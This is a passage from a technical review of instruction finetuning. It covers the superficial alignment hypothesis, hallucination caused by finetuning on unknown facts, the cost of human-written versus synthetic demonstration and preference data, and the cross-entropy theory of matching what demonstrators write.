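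A few crude changes are therefore enough to make a base model start answering. But a model that wins 24 per cent of comparisons is clearly worse than its instruction-finetuned rival. Hewitt and colleagues set a low bar for following instructions, treating any win rate above about 10 per cent as a sign of reasonable responses, and their results don't show that the rest of instruction finetuning is unnecessary.

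### Skills that keep improving with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested tasks where an answer is right or wrong. They finetuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, with up to 10,000 or so examples of grade-school mathematics, coding, instruction following or multihop questions. A multihop question requires several steps, such as finding out which actress played a role and then which government post she held. Scores followed a power law,

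P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The law can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100 per cent, but it fitted the range they tested. Mathematics scores rose in a similar way on GSM1k, a private set of questions used to check for memorised test items.

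They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Format errors fell little further after the first 100 examples. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set, which had 7,500 examples for mathematics. This fits the hypothesis's claim about style but contradicts the claim that a few examples are enough for everything. It doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that 64 examples per task suffice, because that finding was about transfer to other tasks.

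Models need so few examples to learn format because every example teaches the same thing. A pair about cooking and a pair about tax law both train the model to begin an answer, keep to the subject and stop, so 100 pairs repeat the same lesson 100 times. Mathematics problems differ in the steps they need, and one wrong step spoils the answer. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, independently, it will solve about 33 per cent of such problems. If training raises the figure per step to 95 per cent, it will solve about 77 per cent. The answers from before and after this training might look almost identical, and most of their tokens would match.

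In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen and colleagues separated style from skill by training only the model's last layer, the linear map that turns its internal state into token scores. They counted whatever a model can gain this way as superficial. This training was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but it left a gap on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier work suggested.

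### Chat ratings and exam questions

The studies for and against the hypothesis also used different tests. Zhou, Lin and Hewitt and their colleagues had a person or a model read and judge the answers, while those who found limits counted correct answers. Raghavendra and colleagues applied both methods to two copies of Llama 3 8B, one finetuned on LIMA's 1,000 pairs and the other on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. GPT-4o compared the answers using LIMA's judging prompt.

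| Finetuning data (1,000 examples) | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: preferred by GPT-4o | Multihop: correct | Multihop: preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA's general pairs | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| The task itself | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. On multihop questions, it preferred the more accurate model, so chat ratings are not always misleading. But a high rating alone can't show that a model has a skill, which weakens the case that LIMA's 1,000 pairs were enough for anything beyond conversation.

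Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), studied open models finetuned to reproduce the outputs of proprietary models such as ChatGPT. This training improved the models' style and persona and made them follow instructions more closely, but it did far less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowdworkers had trouble telling the imitations from the originals despite clear differences in capability. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that developers with equally capable base models can easily copy each other's persona, but a developer with a weaker base model needs better pretraining.

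That conclusion supports the first half of the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the imitation models learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. Style is what people notice in a casual comparison, so a developer who relies on such comparisons will overestimate what a model has learned from the reference answers.

### Measuring superficiality in bits

Part of the disagreement arose because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capability" and "format" precisely enough to test. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these terms with one quantity, the amount of information someone must add to a model for it to reach a given score.

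They define a task T by a set of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. In grade-school mathematics the inputs are problems and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The score of a program is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

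where P_θ is a program P that can use the model, and len(P) is its length in bits. The formula picks out the shortest program that scores at least δ with the model's help. Without the model, the shortest program has length C(T_δ), and the difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one.

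No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones, each of which sets an upper limit on the complexity. Their programs are Python scripts with some stored data, and the code of standard libraries doesn't count towards the length. Some put a prompt in front of each question, some store training examples and finetune the model on them before answering, and some store the weights of a small add-on that has already been trained. The model compresses the stored text to −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gives that text. This equals the text's cross-entropy loss with logarithms to base 2, so examples the model predicts well add very little to the length.

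The experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining for SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. They tested the models on GSM8K mathematics problems, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which automatically checks whether a model follows instructions such as "do not use commas". Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo3's score to 72.2 per cent. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. The best IFEval scores required programs of a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

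The mathematics result is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis so far, because it comes from exam questions rather than chat ratings. Much of a 545-byte program is code, and the rest is far too short to teach arithmetic, so the ability must already have been in the weights.

A program of 151 kilobytes took the larger Olmo3 to 78.4 per cent. The last six points needed about 275 times as many bits as the whole first program, which also shows how Raghavendra and colleagues could find scores that kept rising. Much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Because a task can need far more information to reach 78 per cent than 72, Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the target score part of their definition. Their results also answer Chen and colleagues. Changing only the last layer of the smaller Olmo3 produced longer programs and lower accuracy than their other methods, so that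 method's failure on mathematics doesn't show that the task needs much new information.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after the full set of later training stages. Before those stages, SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off at 58.4 per cent, which required a program of 50 billion bits, about the size of the model itself. Afterwards its best score was 82.8 per cent, and programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference. The researchers interpret this as later training making accessible what the model had learned in pretraining. The result is equally consistent with later training having added information to the weights that the program would otherwise have had to supply. Between the two checkpoints, SmolLM3 trained on about 12.8 terabytes of further text and then on about 150 gigabytes in its final, post-training stages, which included synthetic questions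 based on the GSM8K training set. They acknowledge that this overlap could explain part of the effect.

The definition resolves the apparent contradiction between LIMA and the studies of skill, because both can be right at different target scores. It doesn't specify how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Finding a short program proves that a task has low complexity given the model, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the complexity is high. The study also gives no estimate of how complex the tasks are without a model. None of the three tasks depends on facts missing from pretraining. Such facts would have to go into the program, so adding many of them would make it long.

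### Training on facts the model does not know

In an essay on reinforcement learning, Goldberg (2023) presents an argument, which he credits to John Schulman of OpenAI, about questions that a model has to answer from memory. Suppose a training pair asks which artist had the most streamed song on Spotify in 2023 and gives the answer "Miley Cyrus". If the pretraining text covered this, finetuning teaches the model to use information it learned in pretraining. If the text ended before 2023, the model has no basis for the answer, but finetuning still raises the probability of "Miley Cyrus".

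The model can fit such a pair in two ways. It can memorise the pair, which Goldberg considers harmless but of little use. Or it can learn, even from a correct reference answer, to respond to any question of this form with a plausible name, whether or not it has any basis for one. It will then make up names in response to other questions, and these will usually be wrong. Goldberg argues that the developer can't simply remove the harmful pairs, because nobody can tell exactly which facts the model has already learned.

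Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so invented ones tend to score badly. Goldberg concludes that questions of this kind require reinforcement learning. He does not extend the argument to creative writing or to instructions that come with their source text, such as summarising. He also admits that a model which never produces "I don't know" can't earn a reward for it, and suggests teaching that response by SFT first. Reinforcement learning discourages guessing only if a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know". If both score 0 and a right answer scores 1, guessing never does worse than abstaining.

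The argument also applies to imitation of ChatGPT. The imitating model and ChatGPT have different knowledge, so the imitator trains on many answers that its own knowledge does not support. Goldberg adds that it may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because ChatGPT abstained. This would help explain the poor factual accuracy that Gudibande and colleagues found, although a weaker base model would make more factual errors in any case.

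In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the central prediction by finetuning a model on factual questions and varying the share of examples whose answers it did not already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the others, but as it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly. The prediction therefore holds, although the slow learning suggests that a short training run would do less damage.

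Other studies disagree about the mechanism. According to the literature review in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that a finetuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training examples. Schulman and Goldberg described the same general lesson. But Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers also became more probable in unrelated contexts. If so, memorising a pair is not as harmless as Goldberg supposed, because the model can then give the memorised name where it is wrong.

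*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar effect. Fully finetuned models, in which all the weights are trained, gave more false answers because they borrowed words from similar examples in the training data. Full finetuning also made the models' knowledge worse. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, taught them little more than how to open a response and which style words to use. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that instruction finetuning adds neither knowledge nor skill. The claim about skill is too strong as a general one, given how much Raghavendra and colleagues' models improved at mathematics. The results probably differ because Ghosh and colleagues studied finetuning for general conversation, while Raghavendra and colleagues trained on one task at a time.

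The claim about knowledge needs qualifying too. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining text ends, and wrote a direct and a multihop question about each. The multihop version of the direct question about Spotify, for example, asked for the artist's father. They finetuned the model on the direct questions and their answers. It then got 65 per cent of those questions right, which is mostly memorisation, and 37 per cent of the multihop questions. A copy first finetuned on older multihop questions scored 81 per cent on the direct questions and 55 per cent on the multihop ones after the same training.

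Finetuning can therefore put new facts into a model, and a model with practice in reasoning makes better use of them. That practice also reduced invented events, though it didn't eliminate them. For the practised model, putting the relevant event into the prompt worked better than finetuning, scoring 86 per cent on direct questions and 71 per cent on multihop ones. Developers who want a model to have current facts can therefore do better by putting them in the prompt than by writing them into reference answers.

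The field's general view had changed little by 2026. In its review of earlier work, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the superficial view as dominant and cites studies in which finetuning a model on new knowledge made it give false answers more often.

These experiments support Schulman and Goldberg's warning about unknown facts better than their conclusion that only reinforcement learning can deal with the problem. That conclusion holds only if developers can't tell what the model knows. Yet Gekhman and colleagues sorted known facts from unknown ones for their experiment, so developers can do this at least roughly for short factual questions. They could then drop the unknown facts from the training pairs, or replace those answers with "I don't know". If Kang and colleagues are right that models copy how their training examples handle unfamiliar questions,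 the second option should teach a model to abstain by imitation alone. It would be much harder to apply to long answers, where one paragraph may mix known and unknown facts.

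## Cost accounts: human-written data and cheaper substitutes

Experiments have not yet settled how many demonstrations a developer has to buy. LIMA learned to answer general requests from about 1,000 pairs, while the models that Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx trained on mathematics were still improving at 7,500. The cost of each demonstration varies even more, because one contributor may spend a minute on a label and another an afternoon on a legal memo.

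### The price of one demonstration

A developer pays for the writer's time, the reviewer's time and some work that fails review. If rejected work is paid for too, each usable demonstration costs

c = (h·w + r·v) / a

where h is the hours spent writing, w the price of an hour of writing, r the hours spent reviewing, v the price of an hour of review, and a the share of demonstrations that pass. The table applies this formula to some made-up but plausible cases.

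| Assumptions | Each usable demonstration | 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of writing at $100 an hour | $50 | $500,000 |
| The same, plus ten minutes of review at $100 an hour, with one in five rejected | $83 | $833,000 |
| Half an hour of writing at $20 an hour | $10 | $100,000 |
| Four hours of writing at $100 an hour | $400 | $4 million |
| Model output at one cent | $0.01 | $100 |

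Under the first row's assumptions, human demonstrations cost 5,000 times as much as model outputs. A human-written dataset the size of LIMA's would cost $50,000, which a university group could afford. The cost objection therefore applies mainly to large collections and to tasks that take an expert several hours.

An hourly price of $100 is realistic for specialists. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data for AI laboratories, pays an average of $111 an hour according to its website, or about $125 according to its chief executive, Brendan Foody. The Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, reports both figures and compares them with $31 an hour for the average AI trainer and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. Those lower figures come from Mercor's own summary of data from job sites.

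Some advertisements offer much more. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists Mercor rates of up to $250 for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for a video editor.

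Workers can earn less than the advertised rate when a company doesn't pay for waiting time or for tasks that run over the time limit, so they bear part of the cost of the demonstration. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications specialist whose project cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that took longer. She also spent unpaid hours waiting for new tasks. In April 2026 the data company Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time.

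Laboratories pay more than the workers receive. Mercor reports paying its contributors over $4 million a day, and its gross revenue in June 2026 was running at about $2 billion a year, or $5.5 million a day. If the two figures describe the same period, customers pay roughly a third more than contributors receive. At that rate, average pay of $111 an hour would cost the customer about $150.

Little public information exists on how long demonstrations take. A 2026 report from The Verge and New York Magazine, available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a Mercor project on which each task took several hours. A retail specialist on another project had eight hours per task at first, then five, then three and a half. At $100 an hour, the cost of a task would fall from $800 to $350.

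They also changed how she worked. Her job was to write requests that a model would fail, and she started asking chatbots how to make them harder, then asking another chatbot to make the text look human-written. Data companies forbid this because they are selling human expertise, and their employees say they constantly struggle to filter out AI-generated text. A developer who pays for human-written data may therefore get some synthetic data anyway, unless someone also pays to detect it.

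### Full answers, grading criteria and judgements

Laboratories now buy much more than demonstrations. On the first project in the Verge report, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal, which the industry calls a rubric. Other contributors grade the rubrics, use them to judge a model's answers, or write out the reasoning that led to an ideal answer.

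*Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) likewise describes scoring guides that laboratories use both to teach models and to evaluate them. In El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei*, a school social worker in Florida explains that her team writes requests based on fictional cases but does not need to write the answers. The model answers the requests, and another team reviews its answers.

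Rubrics became popular because training on code succeeded, according to 凤凰网. A model can check for itself whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write criteria for such work. In effect, they want to extend something like reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to work that has no single right answer.

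A rubric is also better value in one respect, because it can score any number of answers that the model writes itself, while a demonstration gives the model only one answer to imitate. The *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* discusses why laboratories need rubrics more than raw text. Foody's company sells rubrics, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but it fits the workers' accounts.

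Laboratories therefore still pay for full answers, often together with the criteria for judging them, but the reports don't show how much they spend on each. A laboratory may favour rubrics because it already has enough demonstrations or can get them from a model, so the popularity of rubrics doesn't prove that demonstrations failed.

### What it would cost to write the pretraining text

Demonstrations look expensive partly because developers pay almost nothing for the text used in pretraining. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the cost of paying people to write that text. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they compared this cost with the cost of training each model, including hardware, energy and, for some models, the researchers' salaries.

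The estimate uses deliberately low figures. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute, which is a slow typing speed but leaves no time to think, research or edit. They earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 2,000-word blog post costs about $4, and a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion. The same method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but producing its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times as much.

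Even so, the replacement cost was at least ten times the training cost for every model. It was about 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3, which is well outside the range of 10 to 1,000 given in the paper's abstract. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the estimates with the yearly revenue of ten organisations that train large models. The text would cost eight of them more than a tenth of their revenue, and three of them more than all of it.

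The method measures labour and is meant to support the argument that writers deserve payment. It doesn't measure what the text is worth to a developer, who might manage with much less of it if every word cost money. It also can't price instruction data, because it ignores quality. At 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, a 300-word answer takes ten minutes and costs 64 cents. An expert who needs half an hour at $100 an hour costs $50, about 78 times as much, and most of the difference pays for knowledge and thought.

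Half a million dollars for demonstrations is a large sum for a research group, but tiny beside the billions that Kandpal and Raffel estimate for the pretraining text. If pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, as the superficial alignment hypothesis claims, then most of the human work behind a good answer went into writing text that the developer got for free.

### Reused datasets and volunteers

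FLAN and T0 avoided most of the cost of demonstrations by reusing academic datasets. Demonstrations can also come from ordinary websites. For example, many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary, and researchers have collected these posts and summaries as training pairs. But with either source, developers have to accept the tasks and quality available. Academic datasets, for instance, contain many short labels but few long answers to everyday requests.

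Volunteers can write missing data. Super-NaturalInstructions relied on 88 contributors, and in OpenAssistant Conversations (2023) volunteers wrote both the requests and the replies. WildChat (2024) collected conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free use of a chatbot. Kandpal and Raffel cite OpenAssistant Conversations and WildChat as examples of data collected with consent. WildChat is partly synthetic, because people wrote only the requests and a model wrote the answers.

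### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Self-Instruct (2022) made it common to have a model write the tasks as well as the answers. *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025), a dissertation by the method's lead developer, describes it as a way for a language model to produce its own instruction data. The original version used GPT-3 in a loop.

1. People wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one solved example.
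2. The program put eight instructions from the growing pool into a prompt, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.
3. GPT-3 wrote examples for each new instruction. It normally wrote an input and then the output. For classification tasks it chose the label first and then wrote a matching input, because otherwise its inputs tended to fall under a single label.
4. A filter removed instructions too similar to those in the pool, with a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.7 or more. It also removed requests that a text model couldn't handle, such as describing a picture. The remaining tasks joined the pool, and the loop started again.

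This produced about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 examples. The developers then finetuned GPT-3 on its own output, so the method didn't require a stronger model, but the model had to be able to continue a list of instructions sensibly already.

In 2023 a group at Stanford made Alpaca using a simpler version of the procedure. They used the same 175 seed tasks but had a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write 52,000 instruction and output pairs. This cost less than $500, or about one cent a pair, and finetuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them cost less than $100. The same $500 would have bought ten human demonstrations under the assumptions in the first row of the table above.

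Alpaca showed that a small group could afford to train a model to follow instructions. It didn't show that cheap instruction-response pairs are as good as expensive ones. Judges tended to prefer LIMA's answers to Alpaca's, and models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned more of its style than its knowledge.

### Where current open models get their examples

Few laboratories publish their finetuning data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Tülu 3 (2024), its collection of models and training methods, used roughly 940,000 examples for supervised finetuning. These included FLAN data, OpenAssistant and WildChat conversations, and new model-written tasks in mathematics, coding and instruction following. The prompt for each new task described an imaginary person for whom the model should write, to make the tasks more varied.

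The reasoning version of Olmo 3 (2025), from the same institute, depends even more on other models. Many of its demonstrations are long worked solutions from open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. In these recipes, people still write many of the requests, but models write most of the answers. So for open developers, the price of human demonstrations is no longer the main obstacle to instruction finetuning, provided that some model can already do the task well.

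### Demonstrations or preference data on one budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used more than 1,000 finetuning runs to test whether preference judgements improve a model more than demonstrations that cost the same. They finetuned base models first on demonstrations and then on preference data with DPO, varying the share of the budget spent on each. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics.

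Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Budgets ran up to 20,000 examples, of which 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent were demonstrations. Because budgets were measured in examples, the comparison treats a demonstration and a preference judgement as equally expensive. The researchers also assumed that the developer already had the prompts.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. Above that, the best mixtures contained a larger share of preference data as the number of examples grew. On three of the tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations. The pattern was similar with KTO, a second preference method. In mathematics, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

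With preference data alone, running DPO from the base model improved Llama 3.1 8B only modestly at mathematics, and smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. Using less than a tenth of the budget for demonstrations before DPO raised results on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20 per cent. The base model often gave an answer with no working, even when the prompt asked for steps, and DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. A few demonstrations moved that starting point to step-by-step answers, which DPO could then improve. Weakening the penalty helped slightly, which is consistent with this explanation.

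Raghavendra and colleagues then compared prices. GPT-4o cost them $0.0023 to write a mathematics demonstration and $0.0011 to judge a pair, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For human work, they took $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration from one earlier study and $0.67 per judgement from another, and described the ratio as between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1. These figures give a ratio between 1.5 to 1 and 0.75 to 1, so at $0.50 a demonstration is cheaper than a judgement.

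They also recalculated the results for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and instruction following, assuming that a demonstration costs anywhere from a fifth to ten times as much as a judgement. At most of these prices, it was best to finetune on some demonstrations first and spend most of the money on preference data. More demonstrations were worth buying only on small budgets or when they were much cheaper than judgements.

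For difficult work, demonstrations could easily be more expensive than judgements. If an expert needs half an hour to write an answer and five minutes to compare two, a demonstration costs six times as much as a judgement. But five minutes may be too short to check a legal memo properly, and careful checking can take nearly as long as writing. The study had no expert data and no models above 10 billion parameters, so its support for moving money to judgements is strongest for ordinary tasks and small models. The study also supports spending the first part of any budget on demonstrations.

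### Human or synthetic preference data

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. Its cost figures are for preference data, not written demonstrations, so they can't be used as the cost of having people write answers.

The cost comparison uses a price of $1.30 per example for human data. This figure comes from an earlier Anthropic project in which crowdworkers were paid at least $60,000 in total. Dividing that total by the number of examples gives $1.30 to $1.55 each, depending on the count. The project collected attempts to provoke harmful answers, whereas the human datasets in the experiments covered helpfulness and summarisation, so the price is a rough guess at what similar data would cost. The results looked much the same at any price from $1.00 to $1.60.

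To produce synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote conversations with two possible final answers, and Qwen3-32B voted 32 times on which was better. This cost about 1.0 cent an example for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarisation. Nearly all of it paid for judging, which cost $1,053 for the helpfulness conversations, compared with about $16 for writing them. With human experts the writing is usually the expensive part, but here judging cost more because the researchers asked for so many votes.

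The study trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on data budgets of $100 to $1,000. Each model was finetuned on the better answer in each pair, then trained with DPO on the pairs. Because $1,000 buys only 769 human examples, the study added a $13,000 budget for human data, enough for 10,000. The same $1,000 buys about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness examples. A separate model then judged how often each finetuned model's answer beat a stored reference answer on 2,048 prompts per task.

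Most of the helpfulness gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. Models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the human sources, hardly improved in helpfulness with budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The researchers tested no HelpSteer3 budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may catch up well below $13,000.

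On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72 per cent with synthetic data and 59 per cent with human data. Qwen already summarised fairly well before training, and its win rate fell from 41 per cent to 20 per cent after 230 human examples. It returned to its starting level only at about 6,000 examples, which cost $7,800, and reached 53 per cent at 12,000. Splitting $13,000 between the two kinds of data never gave a better average result than the better of the two alone.

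The results of this study depend heavily on which human data is used. HelpSteer3 contains assistant-style answers that annotators compared under explicit guidelines. SHP instead infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, which also reflect jokes and how many people saw a comment. Training on SHP left every model worse than its base model on the helpfulness test, so reusing free human judgements can be worse than not training on them at all. The study doesn't compare synthetic data with the best human data available for purchase.

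The test may also favour synthetic data, because a model chose the winners. To check this, Banerjee and colleagues had two of the researchers judge 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the model agreed with one researcher 72 per cent of the time and with the other 76 per cent, while the researchers agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. On summarisation, the model's agreement with them was 78 and 66 per cent, but they agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time. The model is thus about as reliable a judge as a person on these tasks, though neither is very reliable on summarisation.

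### Errors, narrowness and dependence

A price per example doesn't include the cost of mistakes. Self-Instruct reports a check of 200 generated tasks, in which 92 per cent of the instructions made sense but only 58 per cent of the outputs were correct and acceptable. If each example costs one cent and 58 per cent are usable, a usable example costs 1.7 cents, which is still very cheap. Finding the bad ones is much more expensive if an expert has to check them. At $100 an hour, spending ten minutes on each answer would add almost $17 to every example.

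Automatic checks make instruction data cheaper, but they catch only some kinds of error. For *InstructLR*, Keita, Diarra and colleagues (2025) produced 50,000 instruction pairs in Zarma, a West African language with over six million speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the pairs, and a second Gemini model checked them against grammar rules, glossaries and 3,000 sample sentences. The second model passed 85.8 per cent of the drafts without human review, and five volunteers reviewed the rest. The researchers estimate that this made the dataset 88 per cent cheaper than full human annotation.

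Native speakers preferred the answers of a Llama model finetuned on the resulting data to those of one finetuned on machine-translated instructions in 78 per cent of comparisons. But part of the saving comes from not checking facts. The automatic check and the volunteers' review both covered mainly grammar and fluency, so false statements could pass. Native speakers rated the finetuned model's correctness in Zarma at 2.9 out of 5.

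Synthetic examples can also be too similar. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, synthetic data stopped helping well before $1,000, and Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell from 88 to 79 per cent at the largest budget. The share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that more examples added little new information because they all came from one small model and one judge. A stronger or more varied set of generators might make larger budgets worthwhile, but they didn't test that.

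The price of a synthetic example doesn't include the cost of creating the model that wrote it. The Tülu 3 generator had been finetuned on data that included human work, and Alpaca depended on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had paid to develop. Synthetic data also requires a capable model. Keita and colleagues couldn't use the ordinary Self-Instruct loop because no model was good enough to invent instructions in Zarma, so they generated the instructions in French first. Laboratories with the strongest models face a similar limit on tasks those models can't yet do, which helps explain why they pay specialists to write problems that the models fail to solve.

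## Theory: what training on reference answers rewards

Even if demonstrations were free and a developer could collect as many as training required, the objections about open-ended tasks and the quality of human answers would remain. Both depend on what the cross-entropy loss rewards, and much of that follows from the formula alone.

### Matching the demonstrators' answers

Imagine that a great many people answer the same instruction x, and let q(y | x) be the share of them who write the answer y. For one reference answer, the loss is −log p(y | x), where p is the model's probability for the whole answer. Averaged over all the demonstrators, it is

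−Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. H(q) is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, which is larger the more they vary, and nothing the model does can change it. KL(q ‖ p) is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the demonstrators' answers. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *TS2*, name it as one of the main reasons for using cross-entropy in finetuning.

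For example, suppose demonstrators have to name a puppy, and 50, 30 and 20 per cent of them choose three different names. A model that matches these shares has an average loss of 1.03. One that gives the most popular name a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each has a loss of 1.55. A model that gives any of the three names zero probability has an infinite loss, because −log 0 is infinite. With enough data, cross-entropy therefore penalises a model for settling on one good answer, though the objection about open-ended tasks might suggest the opposite.

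The reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), averages over the model's answers instead. For a model that always gives the favourite name, it is only log(1/0.5), or 0.69. Xu and colleagues call the forward version mean-seeking, because it rewards putting probability wherever the data have some, and the reverse version mode-seeking, because it concentrates probability on promising answers. The penalty in RLHF has the reverse form, but it compares the model with its version from before RLHF instead of with the demonstrators.

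A model that perfectly matches its demonstrators is only as good as they are. If one demonstrator in twenty gets a fact wrong, the model gets it wrong one time in twenty. If all the demonstrators follow the same style guide, or a single model wrote all the demonstrations, the model's answers vary as little as the demonstrations do.

A model can therefore have less variety than its demonstrators only if something prevents it from matching their distribution or alters the match afterwards. Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, alters the match whenever a developer favours the more probable tokens. Limited capacity prevents the match, though its effect on variety is less predictable. The forward divergence penalises omitting an answer so heavily that a model too small to copy q may spread its probability too widely, including over answers that nobody wrote. Limited data is probably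 the most important of these causes for instruction finetuning.

### One reference answer per instruction

Finetuning datasets usually have one answer per instruction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out how a training step on such data changes the model's logits, the scores it gives each possible token and converts into probabilities. If token i has probability p_i, the step changes its logit in proportion to 1 − p_i if it is the reference token and −p_i otherwise.

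In their example, four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference is the token with 0.2. The logits move by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. After one step of that size, the probabilities are 0.26, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.09, so the alternative that was initially most likely has lost the most probability. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "I like coffee". Training on it lowers the probability of "tea", which is also a sensible continuation.

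With many demonstrators these movements balance. If a share q_i of them write token i at this point, the average movement of its logit is

q_i · (1 − p_i) + (1 − q_i) · (−p_i) = q_i − p_i

which is zero when the model's probability equals the share. If 60 per cent write "coffee" and 40 per cent "tea", the model settles at 0.6 and 0.4. With a single reference, q_i is 1 for that token and 0 for all the rest, so the movement stops only when the model is certain. Li and colleagues describe this as a lack of any natural stopping point.

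One answer per instruction need not do this much damage, because the model uses the same parameters for every instruction. Given a thousand requests for a puppy's name, each worded differently and answered once, it can learn how often people choose each name, as long as it can't memorise which name went with which request. But it can memorise these pairings if it trains several times on a small dataset. Li and colleagues similarly consider the problem less serious in pretraining, because the dataset is so large. Memorisation may explain why LIMA's answers improved even as its loss on unseen answers got worse, since it can make a model overconfident in one good way to reply.

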